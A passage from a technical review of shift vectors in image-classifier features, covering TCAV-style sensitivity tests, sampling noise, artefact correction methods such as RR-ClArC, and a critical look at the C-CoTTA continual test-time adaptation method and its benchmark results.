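| One mean vector for all scanners | 14.13 | 14.99 |
| One mean vector per scanner | 11.33 | 13.81 |
| Affine map | 9.64 | 14.45 |

Giving each scanner its own vector reduced the distance more than sharing one did, as the example with two groups would suggest, but 61% of the distance remained in the first network and 79% in the second. An affine map, which can also rotate and stretch the features, reduced the distance further in the first network but did worse than the separate vectors in the second. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) similarly concludes, from other evidence, that matching means or covariances can only partly remove the shift, although its plots suggest a simple offset because the clouds of features keep much the same shape from scanner to scanner. Hou and Huang did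 not test diagnosis on these slides, so their results don't show whether the remaining distance would affect a classifier.

### Richer summaries and what they cost

A more detailed summary can capture some of what the single vector misses, but it needs more data or more labels. The table assumes 768 features and ten classes.

| Summary | Numbers to estimate | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-level vector | 768 | Unlabelled target images |
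| Class-level vectors | 7,680 | Class labels or predictions |
| Subspace with three directions | Up to 2,304 | Several domains, or the same objects recorded in each domain |
| Covariance matrix | 295,296 | Many unlabelled target images |
| Concept activation region | Depends on the boundary | Examples from all parts of the region |

Class-level vectors are harder to estimate accurately than a single shift vector because each one averages only part of the batch. If the total variance of the features is tr Σ, the mean of n independent images has an expected squared error of tr Σ / n. With 768 features of variance 1, a batch of 64 images gives a typical error of √(768/64), or about 3.5. If the same batch is split evenly over ten classes, the error for each class mean is about 11. A class-level shift shorter than that would be hard to tell from chance.

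One compromise is to use the classes only to balance the average. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested this on images of white blood cells, with 15 networks, three target datasets and six mixtures of cell types. Standardising the features with the target's overall mean and spread made results worse in 6 of the 18 combinations of dataset and mixture. Averaging the means of the predicted classes, so that each class counted equally, improved the average result in all 18. The mean gain was 0.053 in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights all classes equally. Unlike AUC, macro-F1 depends on the actual decisions, so it can reflect the benefit of removing an offset. Balancing both the mean and the spread gave a gain of 0.059 with predicted labels and 0.098 with true labels, so wrong predictions reduced the gain considerably.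 Sharma and Tapadiva recommend batches of more than 32 images.

He and colleagues go further and remove the differences within each class. This helped on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the unwanted attribute was a chest tube, which is used to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so equalising the overall means removed much of the information the task needed. Removing only the within-class differences recovered most of the lost performance. Fitting this correction requires images labelled for both the task and the attribute, but applying it requires no labels.

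A subspace covers several directions, so it suits a shift that varies from image to image or from scanner to scanner. The means of four datasets can differ in at most three independent directions, and Sharma and Tapadiva projected out all three. Macro-F1 rose by 0.063 on average on the datasets not used for training. It did not fall on the training dataset, because only 3–16% of the variation that separates cell types lay in the removed directions. The gain was 0.145 for one general-purpose network but only 0.01 to 0.05 for the DinoBloom networks, which specialise in blood cells. Hou and Huang used up to 16 directions, which they estimated from paired scans that most hospitals would not have.

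*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) replaces the linear classifier behind a CAV with a kernel-based one, whose boundary can curve. A concept matters for an image if the image's features fall in a region occupied by examples of the concept. The resulting scores agreed better with human annotations than TCAV scores did. For domains, a region could cover two groups that moved in different ways, or a cloud of features that changed shape while its mean stayed the same. But a curved boundary has no single normal vector, so there is no vector to subtract from the features and no fixed direction along which to measure a model's sensitivity.

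## How can one test whether a model depends on the shift?

A long shift vector means that the features have moved, but the movement may hardly affect the model's output. TCAV measures that effect for concepts. It needs only a vector and a set of images, so a shift vector v can replace the CAV.

### Sensitivity along the shift

As in TCAV, the sensitivity of an output h at a target image x is

S(x) = ∇h(g(x)) · v

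The score for a class is the share of its images with S(x) above zero. The class labels should come from people, since predicted labels would leave out the images that the model misclassifies because of the shift.

The output should be the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, because a single class score can miss the cause of a wrong label, as it did for the cockatoos.

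When the output is the lead, a score near 1 means moving further from the source raises the lead for almost every image of the class. A score near 0 means it lowers the lead or has no effect for almost every image. Schnoor and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 as a neutral influence, but the score is also 0.5 when the shift strongly raises the lead for half of the images and strongly lowers it for the rest.

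The target images have already shifted, so S(x) measures the effect of shifting them further. Reversing its sign gives the effect of starting to undo the shift. Sensitivities at source images measure the effect of starting the shift, and in a nonlinear network they can differ from those at target images.

The size of the sensitivities matters as well as their sign. Suppose four source images have leads of 2, 1.5, 2.5 and 3, and sensitivities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and −4. The fourth image's lead should fall to −1 and its label should change, even though the score of 0.75 looks favourable. If all four sensitivities were −0.1, the score would be 0 but no label would change.

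This comparison works only if v keeps its length, unlike a CAV scaled to length 1. S(x) then estimates how much the whole shift changes the lead. *Controllable Continual Test-Time Adaptation* also keeps the length when it uses these sensitivities as a training penalty.

### A full step instead of a derivative

S(x) only estimates the effect of moving all the way along v, because the gradient can change along the way. Suppose a source image's lead is 2 + t − 4 max(0, t − 0.25) after it has moved a fraction t of the way. The sensitivity at the start is +1, which predicts a final lead of 3, but the actual final lead is 0. At the target end, the sensitivity is −3, so even its sign has changed.

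One can avoid this error by taking the whole step and running the rest of the network again. If m stands for the lead as a function of the features, the effect on a source image is

D(x) = m(g(x) + v) − m(g(x))

For a target image, the corresponding effect is m(g(x)) − m(g(x) − v). If everything after the chosen layer is linear, D(x) and S(x) are equal.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, compared a finite step with TCAV's derivative. One of their tests resembles a distribution shift. They raised the contrast of the cancerous images in a lymph node dataset and trained a network to detect cancer, so that the network could learn to rely on contrast. Then they changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed.

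They checked how often each method correctly ranked a pair of images by this change, where guessing would give 50%. They also measured how well a single direction could represent the feature movements of all the images.

| Layer | Finite step | Derivative | Fit of a single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% | 50% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% | 37% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% | 80% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% | 84% |

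The finite step did better in every layer. Much of the gap may come from a difference in what the two methods measured. The finite step measured the change in the class's probability, while the TCAV comparison used the cosine between the gradient and the CAV, which discards the gradient's size. Pfau and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the derivative's linear approximation, but their own figures give reason to doubt this. A very short step should give nearly the same result as a derivative, yet in the first layer a step a hundred times shorter still ranked 81% of pairs correctly, and the average effect grew in proportion to the step over that range.

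The last column is relevant to shift vectors because it tests whether one vector can describe the movement at all. For a second task, in which the textures of clothes changed, the fit was only 24–44%. The printed formula for the fit gives the part that the direction misses, but the discussion treats higher values as better. Within the table, the fit does not predict ranking accuracy, since the finite step ranked 89% of pairs correctly in the layer with the worst fit.

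### How much of the vector is noise

Any test along v inherits the errors in v. The previous section gave the sampling error of one mean. Subtracting one mean from another adds their variances. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, give the covariance of a difference of means for all features together:

Σ_s / n_s + Σ_t / n_t

Here n_s and n_t are the numbers of source and target images. The diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of each entry of the vector. Adding them up gives the expected squared length of the error in the estimated vector v̂:

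E‖v̂ − v‖² = tr Σ_s / n_s + tr Σ_t / n_t

The last layer of WideResNet-28-10, the CIFAR-10 classifier from the first section, has 640 features. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and the source means are exact. A shift vector estimated from a batch of 200 images then has an error of typical length √(640/200), or about 1.8. If the batch contains 20 images of each class, the error in a class-level vector is √(640/20), or about 5.7. It is reasonable to treat the source means as exact because a mean over 50,000 training images has an error of only 0.11.

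In a space with this many dimensions, the error is nearly at right angles to the true vector, so it lengthens the estimate and rotates it away from the true direction. In a batch of 200, a true shift of length 2 would appear to be about 2.7 long and would be off by an angle of about 42 degrees. For a class-level vector from 20 images, the apparent length would be 6 and the angle about 71 degrees. If the true vector had a cosine of 0.95 with a class-to-class vector, the estimate's cosine would be about 0.32.

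The sensitivity is much less noisy than the vector. For a fixed gradient z, its variance is

τ² = zᵀ (Σ_s / n_s + Σ_t / n_t) z

If the gradient has length 1 and the features are uncorrelated, the standard error of the sensitivity is 1/√200, or 0.07, for the whole batch and 0.22 for a class of 20. The error in v̂ is spread over 640 directions, but only the part along the gradient affects the sensitivity, so a vector can be 42 degrees off and still give a usable result.

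Real features vary most in a few directions, and the directions that separate the classes are often among them. A classifier's gradient tends to point along these directions, which makes τ larger. One can estimate τ without the full covariance matrix by taking the dot product of z with each target image's features and dividing the variance of these products by n_t.

More images reduce the noise. Averaging the vectors of ten batches would reduce the error from 1.8 to about 0.6, but only if the domain and the network stay the same, and both change during continual adaptation. The formula also leaves out errors from wrong predicted labels, which do not shrink as the batch grows.

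### A null comparison from one domain

C-CoTTA has no counterpart to TCAV's significance test. For a shift vector, one could compare the result with vectors from random splits of a single domain. This comparison is a suggestion made here, not an established test:

1. Draw two sets of source images at random, with the same sizes as the source and target samples behind v.
2. Subtract one mean from the other. Both sets come from the same domain, so the true difference is zero and the resulting vector is pure noise.
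3. Compute this vector's length and its average effect on the lead of each class, using the same test images as for v.
4. Repeat this 500 times and count how often the null vectors give a result at least as extreme as v.

The null vectors should keep their lengths, because scaling them to length 1 would make a tiny accidental difference look as important as a real shift. The TCAV score is a poor choice for the comparison because it has the same problem. Even a meaningless direction often scores close to 0 or 1.

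Random splits are also a better null than directions drawn uniformly from the whole feature space, because sampling noise is largest where the features vary most, and a split reproduces this pattern. If the target's class proportions are known, the second set can be sampled to match them. A result beyond this null then can't come from the change in proportions alone.

A deployed system may no longer have source images, so its developers could run the comparison beforehand and store the thresholds. If they did not, one can split a target batch in half and subtract one half's mean from the other's. The expected squared length of this difference is 4 tr Σ_t / n_t, so the difference is typically twice as long as the error in the mean of the whole batch.

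Pfau and colleagues give some evidence for this kind of test. They shuffled the concept labels among the images, trained a CAV on each shuffled set, and used the results as the null distribution. They tried it on pairs that seemed unrelated, such as texture and the class "great white shark". TCAV with its t-test gave a significant effect in every layer. Replacing only the t-test with shuffling lowered the rate of significant results to 60%. Using the finite step as well lowered it to 13%, and to 0% after correcting for multiple tests. Some of these "false positives" may be real effects, because nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture for sharks.

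Shuffling domain labels between source and target images would be a close alternative to splitting one domain. With either null, a large enough sample will make even a trivial shift statistically significant, so it makes sense to also report the size of the effect on the lead.

### Stable vectors and unstable scores

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how CAVs vary with the choice of random images, holding the concept images fixed while increasing the number of random images, N. For logistic regression, they proved that the CAV's total variance falls as 1/N, assuming that the CAV converges as N grows. They derived the same rate for support vector machines and the difference of means.

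Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments used between 10 and 300 random images at a time and covered photographs, tables, text and vision-language models. The variance of the CAV fell roughly as 1/N in all of them, where N is the number of random images, but in most cases the variance of the TCAV score soon stopped falling. They explain this by images whose sensitivity is close to zero. The score is the fraction of images with positive sensitivity, so a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign for one of these images and change the score by that image's full share.

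If an image's true sensitivity is exactly zero, its estimated sensitivity is equally likely to be positive or negative, however precise the CAV becomes. If the true sensitivity is small but not zero, the estimated sign eventually becomes reliable, but this can take many random images. For example, suppose the true sensitivity is 0.05 and the estimate has a standard error of 1/√N, where N is the number of random images. The sign is then wrong 31% of the time with 100 images and almost never with 10,000.

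To get a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random images as possible. In their test on tabular data, this method's vector varied least for a given amount of computing time. To get a stable score, they recommend averaging several independent runs with a modest number of images each. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

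Shift vectors have the same sign problem, but the 1/N result is less useful for them. Source images, which are usually plentiful, replace the random ones. The remaining noise comes from the target batch, which corresponds to the concept images that Wenkmann and Garreau hold fixed, so adding more source images can't reduce it.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing vote with a gradual one. They divide each sensitivity by its standard error τ and apply Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero:

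vote = Φ(κ S(x) / τ)

The constant κ sets how sharply the vote changes when the sensitivity is near zero. A very large κ recovers the original TCAV. With κ = 1, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normal errors and no prior preference for any value. If τ is 0.2, a sensitivity of 0.1 contributes 0.69 instead of 1, and a sensitivity of 0.6 contributes 0.999.

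This reduces the instability but does not remove it. For an image with a true sensitivity of zero, the vote with κ = 1 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, no matter how many images were used to compute the vector. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the hard vote.

Schnoor and colleagues also disagree with the advice to average several runs. Splitting a fixed number of images among several vectors makes each vector noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. They propose computing one vector from all the images instead. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), this method gives the same expected score as averaging s separate runs, and under their assumptions the score's variance is no larger. For a true sensitivity of zero, their formulas give a variance of 0.032 with the single vector, compared with 0.05 when averaging five runs.

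They tested this with ten visual attributes and ten classes of birds, drawing new images 250 times for each setting. The smooth score with the smaller κ varied least and the hard score varied most. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the smoothing mainly affects how much confidence the scores indicate.

The scarcity of target images is a strong reason to use a single shift vector. Splitting the batch of 200 into five would raise the error of each vector from 1.8 to 4. The smooth vote is also easy to compute from the estimate of τ above, but it measures confidence in the sign of an effect, not its size. With enough images, a shift that lowers every lead by a negligible amount will still score close to 0.

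### What the two sets contribute

A CAV also depends on the negative set its user chooses. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) call this choice "rather arbitrary" and illustrate the danger with an attack. They manipulated a CAV in one layer of a ResNet-18 to push the sensitivities of three CIFAR-10 classes towards signs picked in advance. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show how much an honest choice of random images would change the scores.

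Most of this freedom disappears for a shift vector, because the training data determine the source set. But nobody selects the incoming images, which define the other end of the vector. The vector includes any average difference between those images and the source set.

The bird experiment in *α-TCAV* shows how a reference vector can mislead. An attribute such as wing colour is common in some species and rare in others, so the difference between all birds with it and all birds without it partly reflects the mix of species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore computed a second reference vector by averaging the differences within each species. For some combinations of attribute and class, the two vectors gave considerably different scores. Using more images did not help, because the estimate still converged on a direction that combined the attribute with species differences. A domain-level shift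 vector has the same problem when class proportions change.

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled if it also represents concepts other than the one in its label. Besides the false result for red triangles described in the second section, they found that CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often point in partly opposite directions. The CAV for "red" therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green". They recommend checking whether the cosines between related CAVs agree with what is known about the concepts.

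Entanglement applies fully to shift vectors, since they have no label that limits what they should contain. One can still check them by comparing their directions, as with concept activation vectors. Different kinds of noise should give similar vectors, and the vector for brightening should be roughly opposite to the one for darkening. A high cosine similarity between a shift vector and a class-to-class vector is a reason to check whether the class proportions changed, although a real shift can also point in that direction.

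In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) try to separate correlated concepts by measuring how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class label. When two concepts explain the same variation, the method credits the stronger one. It also reports how much variation the concepts leave unexplained.

Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a microscope artefact (the visible edge of a lens). They then examined it with images in which the artefact was increasingly common among melanomas. Their method gave the artefact less than 1% of the total importance in the last two layers, but TCAV scores stayed high, both with classifier-based CAVs and with differences of means. They count these high scores as false positives because the network could not have learned to use the artefact.

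That conclusion would be premature for distribution shift, because noise can change a network's output even if the network never saw noise in training and so never learned to rely on it. Sensitivity to something new may therefore be what the test should detect. The experiment does show that a high score is not evidence that the model learned a shortcut. One could check whether the output responds to the artefact by comparing the predictions for individual images with and without it.

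### Layers and positions

The same test can give contradictory results in different layers. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs of two layers consistent if adding the first layer's CAV has the same effect in the second layer as adding the second layer's own CAV. They proved that two CAVs can be consistent for all inputs only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a function whose output doesn't change when the first CAV is added to its input. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition.

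They also measured how often the TCAV scores of different layers agreed on the sign of the effect. Their measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 on their artificial images of coloured shapes and 0.868 on ImageNet. At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest (a value of 0.5 or lower) for 23% of the combinations of concept and class on the artificial images and 14% on ImageNet. They recommend testing several layers.

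*GCAV* (2025) combines the CAVs of several layers into one and reports scores that vary less from layer to layer. Less variation does not make the scores more accurate. Nicolson and colleagues think that the layers represent different aspects of a concept. If so, some of the variation reflects real differences between layers.

Shift vectors share this weakness, and a shift that leaves the mean unchanged in one layer can change it in the next. Suppose a feature is −1 for half of the source images and 1 for the other half, and the shift moves these values to −2 and 2. The mean is still zero. If the next step replaces negative values with zero, as it does in many networks, the mean after that step is 0.5 for the source images and 1 for the shifted images.

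With shift vectors, a large disagreement between layers is a sign that a single vector describes the shift poorly in at least some of them. The effect D(x) can be compared between layers because it is always a change in the lead, even though the vectors' lengths have different units. If an experimenter has a clean and a noisy copy of the same photograph, adding the actual movement of its features to the clean features gives the noisy copy's output, whichever layer is used. The effects can therefore differ between layers only because v replaces each image's own movement with the average.

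A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs in convolutional layers on examples with stripes only on the left or only on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand CAV had a high score, while the right-hand one often had no significant effect. They recommend computing the length of the CAV's entries at each position and mapping the results.

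Whether a shift vector records positions depends on the layer. Many networks average each feature over all positions before the final classifier, and only a vector computed before that averaging keeps them. The positions can be useful because random grain should give a fairly even map, whereas a new scanner that adds a black border should stand out at the edges. However, keeping them makes the vector noisier. With 640 features at each of 64 positions, each with variance 1, the error from a batch of 200 rises from 1.8 to about 14.

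## Does controlling the shift vector make an adapting model more accurate?

A model's sensitivity along a vector depends on its weights, so training can reduce that sensitivity if it is added to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Researchers first did this with CAVs to stop networks from relying on artefacts such as timestamps. C-CoTTA does the same with the shift vector while the model is in use.

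### Penalising sensitivity to an artefact

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which computes a CAV for an artefact and uses it to correct the network. The two original versions replace the features' component along the CAV with a constant. For features a and a CAV v of length 1, the corrected features are

a′ = a − (a · v) v + (z · v) v

where z is a reference point. Projective ClArC uses the mean of images without the artefact as z and needs no further training. If v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 3), for example, the features (5, 2) become (1, 2). Augmentative ClArC uses the mean of images with the artefact, so that every image seems to contain it. The layers after the correction then need more training because, as Delzer and Bender explain, the network at first tends to assign every image to the class that the artefact used to indicate.

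Both versions treat all images and all classes alike, which can greatly reduce accuracy. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) hid a pattern in the least significant bits of skin-lesion photographs and trained an EfficientNet-B0 on them. Applying Projective ClArC reduced the network's accuracy on clean images from 84% to 20%.

Their own version, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), leaves the features alone and trains the network with an additional loss, the square of TCAV's sensitivity:

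L_RR = (∇h(g(x)) · v)²

The full loss is the usual classification loss on labelled images plus λ times this term, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Adding up the sensitivities of a network's class scores can hide them, because they can cancel. If moving along v raises one class score by 3 and lowers another by 3, the sum is 0, although the gap between the scores changes by 6. Dreyer and colleagues got better results by multiplying each class score by +1 or −1 at random before adding. The expected square of the total sensitivity is then the sum of the squared sensitivities, which is 18 in this example and zero only if no score responds to v. They also applied the penalty to a single class, which stopped a network from using timestamps to recognise tench, a kind of fish, without making it worse at recognising digital clocks.

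They tested three networks on four datasets. RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the artefact in all 12 cases, including one tie. For a VGG16 trained on the skin photographs, this accuracy rose from 35% to 57%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76% to 74%. The TCAV score for the artefact fell from 0.84 to 0.49, close to the 0.5 they expected from a network that ignores it. Accuracy on clean images fell more for EfficientNet-B0, from 84% to 79%. Pahde and colleagues used RR-ClArC for their comparison of filter and pattern vectors, described in the third section.

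C-CoTTA's domain loss has almost the same form:

L_domain = Σ |∇h(g(x)) · v|

Here v is the domain-level shift vector, and the sum covers the images in the batch. The loss uses an absolute value instead of a square, so an image with four times the sensitivity of another adds four times as much, not 16 times. Delzer and Bender list a similar variant of RR-ClArC. *Controllable Continual Test-Time Adaptation* does not specify how the method combines the sensitivities of several class scores, so they might cancel here too.

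The two methods differ more in their training conditions than in their formulas. Dreyer and colleagues trained with correct labels and froze every layer up to the one with the CAV to keep the artefact's direction the same. C-CoTTA has no labels, and it updates every layer, so its stored source prototypes can become outdated.

### Learning from a stream of unlabelled images

Continual test-time adaptation means adapting a model during use to a target domain that keeps changing. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learned from clear daylight scenes and then meets snow and fog. For each batch of unlabelled images, the model predicts the classes and updates its weights, usually just once. It can't go back to earlier images or the training data, and it isn't told when the domain changes.

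Their survey names two main risks. Errors can accumulate because the model learns from its own predictions, some of which are wrong. The model can also lose what it learned in its original training, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

A common safeguard is to keep two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights θ follow the student's as a moving average:

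θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student

With α = 0.99, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the student after each batch, so one bad batch changes it very little. CoTTA, a 2022 method that drew many researchers to the subject, works like this and also resets some randomly chosen weights to their original values. Tian and Lyu (2024), in *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, object that most such methods update all the weights, which can erase knowledge that domains share.

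C-CoTTA is also built on a teacher and a student. If the teacher gives class c the probability p_c and the student gives it q_c, the student's basic loss is the symmetric cross-entropy:

L_self = −Σ (q_c ln p_c + p_c ln q_c)

If there are two classes and the teacher assigns one a probability of 80%, this loss is lowest when the student assigns that class about 91%. The student therefore learns to be more confident than its teacher, even if the teacher is wrong.

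### What C-CoTTA adds

C-CoTTA adds the domain loss and a class loss to this base:

L = L_self + λ₁ L_domain + λ₂ L_class

The procedure is as follows:

1. Before adaptation starts, compute the class-to-class vectors from the source prototypes.
2. For each batch, compute the features and predict the classes.
3. Subtract the source prototype from the batch's mean to get the domain-level shift vector, and calculate the domain loss.
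4. Set aside the images with uncertain predictions, compute the class-level shift vectors from the rest, and calculate the class loss.
5. Update the student's weights to reduce the total loss, then update the teacher.

The class loss compares the movement of each class i with the direction from that class to every other class j:

L_class = Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(v_i, u_ij)

Here v_i is the class-level shift vector and u_ij is the class-to-class vector, so a cosine of 1 between them means class i has moved straight towards class j.

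We can see which movements lower this loss by adding a third class to the bird example. The source prototypes are (4, 2) for cockatoos, (3, 3) for gulls and (2, 4) for egrets, so the gull prototype lies halfway between the other two.

| Class | Movement | Cosines with the directions to the other two classes | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockatoo | (−1, 2) | 0.95 and 0.95 | 1.90 |
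| Cockatoo | (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Cockatoo | (1, −1) | −1 and −1 | −2 |
| Cockatoo | (0.01, −0.01) | −1 and −1 | −2 |
| Gull | (1, −1) | 1 and −1 | 0 |

The loss is high when the noise moves the cockatoos towards the other birds, and lowest when it moves them directly away. The loss depends only on direction, so a movement of (0.01, −0.01) gives the same loss as one a hundred times longer in the same direction. Short movements affect training more, because the gradient of a cosine is inversely proportional to the vector's length. A class that has barely moved therefore gets the largest gradient, even though its measured direction may be mostly sampling noise.

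The last row shows a more serious problem. The gulls have moved exactly onto the cockatoos' source prototype, yet they add nothing to the loss, because moving towards the cockatoos also takes them away from the egrets. Each class's contribution is the dot product of its movement, scaled to length 1, with the sum of the unit vectors towards all the other classes. The loss therefore discourages movement towards the other classes overall but can leave a collision with one of them unpenalised, whereas the paper describes it as preventing any class from shifting towards the others.

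Few classes in a real feature space lie exactly between two others. If ten classes are all equally far apart, the directions from one class to the rest are 60 degrees apart. Moving straight towards one class then contributes 1 for that class and 0.5 for each of the other eight, or 5 in total, so the loss does discourage it. There is also a good reason for the outward push, since the paper reports that classes draw closer together in the target domain, as Bao, Deng and He found in CLIP.

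### Results in 2024

The paper tested C-CoTTA on CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes. The 15 corruptions followed one another at full severity. These are the average error rates, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.4 | 83.0 |
| Recomputed normalisation | 20.4 | 35.4 | 72.0 |
| CoTTA | 16.3 | 32.5 | 62.7 |
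| C-CoTTA without either added loss | 15.66 | 31.19 | 60.56 |
| With the domain loss only | 15.16 | 30.68 | 59.75 |
| With the class loss only | 14.94 | 30.42 | 59.67 |
| With both losses | 14.71 | 29.92 | 59.43 |

C-CoTTA had the lowest average error of the methods compared, ahead of the closest competitor by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points. But the base method accounted for 92% to 97% of its improvement over the unadapted network. Adding the two losses lowered the error by a further 0.95, 1.27 and 1.13 points. When the class loss was already in use, adding the domain loss lowered the error by only 0.23, 0.50 and 0.24 points.

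The method in the second row of the table uses a quantity related to the shift vector. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each feature and divide by a stored standard deviation. The method recomputes both numbers from the incoming images, which centres and rescales the features at many depths of the network without any training. This alone achieved 80% of C-CoTTA's improvement on CIFAR-10-C, but only 47% on ImageNet-C. Correcting the average movement of the features can therefore help a great deal, while penalising sensitivity to the remaining movement has helped much less.

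Each loss lowered the error on all three datasets, with or without the other, but the gains were small. The paper does not report how much the results vary across repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of a difference of 0.23 points is chance. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were also chosen by comparing accuracy on ImageNet-C, one of the benchmarks in the table, which requires labels that a deployed system does not have.

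Results for the same method can differ by more than this between papers. For DSS, another adaptation method, *Controllable Continual Test-Time Adaptation* reports an error of 64.6% on ImageNet-C, while *Maintaining Consistent Inter-Class Topology in Continual Test-Time Adaptation* reports 62.2%.

Changing the order of the corruptions made little difference to C-CoTTA's lead on the two CIFAR sets. Over ten orders, its error averaged 14.7%, 29.5% and 55.5% on the three benchmarks, against 16.3%, 32.6% and 57.9% for CoTTA. The main result is therefore unlikely to have depended on one lucky order. But the paper again gives only averages, and does not repeat the test without the added losses.

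The largest differences appeared when the paper ran through the 15 corruptions ten times:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 15.7 | 32.4 | 68.2 |
| C-CoTTA | 11.6 | 27.2 | 52.6 |

On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA's error began to rise in the later cycles, while C-CoTTA's kept falling or stayed level. This fits the argument that uncontrolled movement of the classes makes errors accumulate. However, each cycle reuses the same images, so from the second cycle on, the model has already trained, without labels, on the images it classifies. Some of the improvement may come from this repetition.

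The ten-cycle test also lacks a version without the two losses, so the advantage over CoTTA may come partly or mostly from the base method. Its table may contain mistakes. It lists a 31.2% error on CIFAR-100-C for TENT, a method that trains the model to make more confident predictions, but TENT's error was 60.9% in a single pass through the same corruptions. As with the other tests, no spread over runs is reported.

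### What the penalties can get wrong

The domain loss makes the model less sensitive to the shift, but a model may need that sensitivity to tell its classes apart. In the two-bird classifier, for example, the cockatoo's lead over the egret is the dot product of the features with (1, −1), and the shift (−1, 2) changes it by −3. Removing the part of (1, −1) that lies along the shift leaves (0.4, 0.2). The shift then no longer affects the lead, but the difference in lead between the two source prototypes falls from 4 to 0.4.

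Larger weights could restore the difference, but they would also magnify the ordinary variation between images. If the features vary equally in all directions, the classes end up 32% as far apart as before, measured in standard deviations. The loss is large because the shift has a cosine of 0.95 with the direction from cockatoo to egret. With a cosine of 0.5, the classes would keep 87% of their separation, and with a cosine of 0 they would keep all of it.

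Projection has the same drawback, as described in the fifth section, and centring avoids it when all the images move together. C-CoTTA doesn't completely remove the sensitivity, because λ₁ balances the domain loss against the others, and the domain loss needs a small enough weight to preserve the classes.

The same conflict arises in artefact correction. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer et al., 2024) describes a network that uses hurdles to recognise horses. Its direction for hurdles is related to its direction for stripes, so suppressing hurdles can make it harder to tell horses from zebras. The paper found that artefact CAVs were strongly correlated with other concept directions, and proposed correcting an image only if it seems to contain the artefact or if the network predicts an affected class. Checking each image for the shift would help C-CoTTA only when a batch mixes clean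 and shifted images, because otherwise every image in the batch has shifted.

For a given gradient, doubling the length of the shift vector v doubles the domain loss. This is partly desirable, since a longer shift can change the output more. Making the network's features ten times larger and its later weights ten times smaller leaves the loss unchanged, because the two changes cancel. But sampling noise and changes in the weights can also lengthen v, and so increase the loss without any change in the data.

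The domain loss can also fall without making the model less sensitive to the shift. If training adjusts v along with the gradient, it can shorten v and leave the model just as sensitive per unit of movement. The paper reports a smaller distance between the source and target prototypes for C-CoTTA than for SATA, a competing method, and cites this as evidence of lower sensitivity, but that distance is the squared length of v and doesn't measure sensitivity. Measuring the TCAV score or the effect of a full step along v before and after adaptation, as in the previous section, would have tested the claim directly.

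Wrong predicted labels are the main danger for the class loss, and the paper lists them among its limitations. They can even reverse the effect of the loss. In the fourth section's two-class example, the entropy filter kept only one of three noisy cockatoos, the one at (1, 4), which was misclassified with high confidence as an egret. If no other images in the batch are labelled as egrets, the egrets' target prototype is (1, 4) and their shift vector is (−1, 0). The cosine between this vector and the direction from egret to cockatoo, (2, −2), is −0.71. Training can lower the cosine towards −1 by moving the photograph's features further from the cockatoos, even though the photograph shows a cockatoo.

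The class-level vectors are also noisy when there are 1,000 classes. A random batch of 64 ImageNet photographs contains only about two pairs from the same class, so most target prototypes would be the features of a single image. The difference from the source prototype then includes whatever is unusual about that photograph as well as the effect of the corruption. Used alone, the class loss lowered the error on ImageNet-C by 0.89 points, but it may have done so by moving individual images away from classes the model had not predicted rather than by controlling the movement of whole classes.

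### Later methods

The 2024 results are no longer the best on these benchmarks, and two newer methods work without a domain-level shift vector. The 2026 survey by Maharana and colleagues divides the field into methods that change the training objective, update few parameters, or change the architecture, for example by adding a teacher. C-CoTTA combines a teacher with new objectives.

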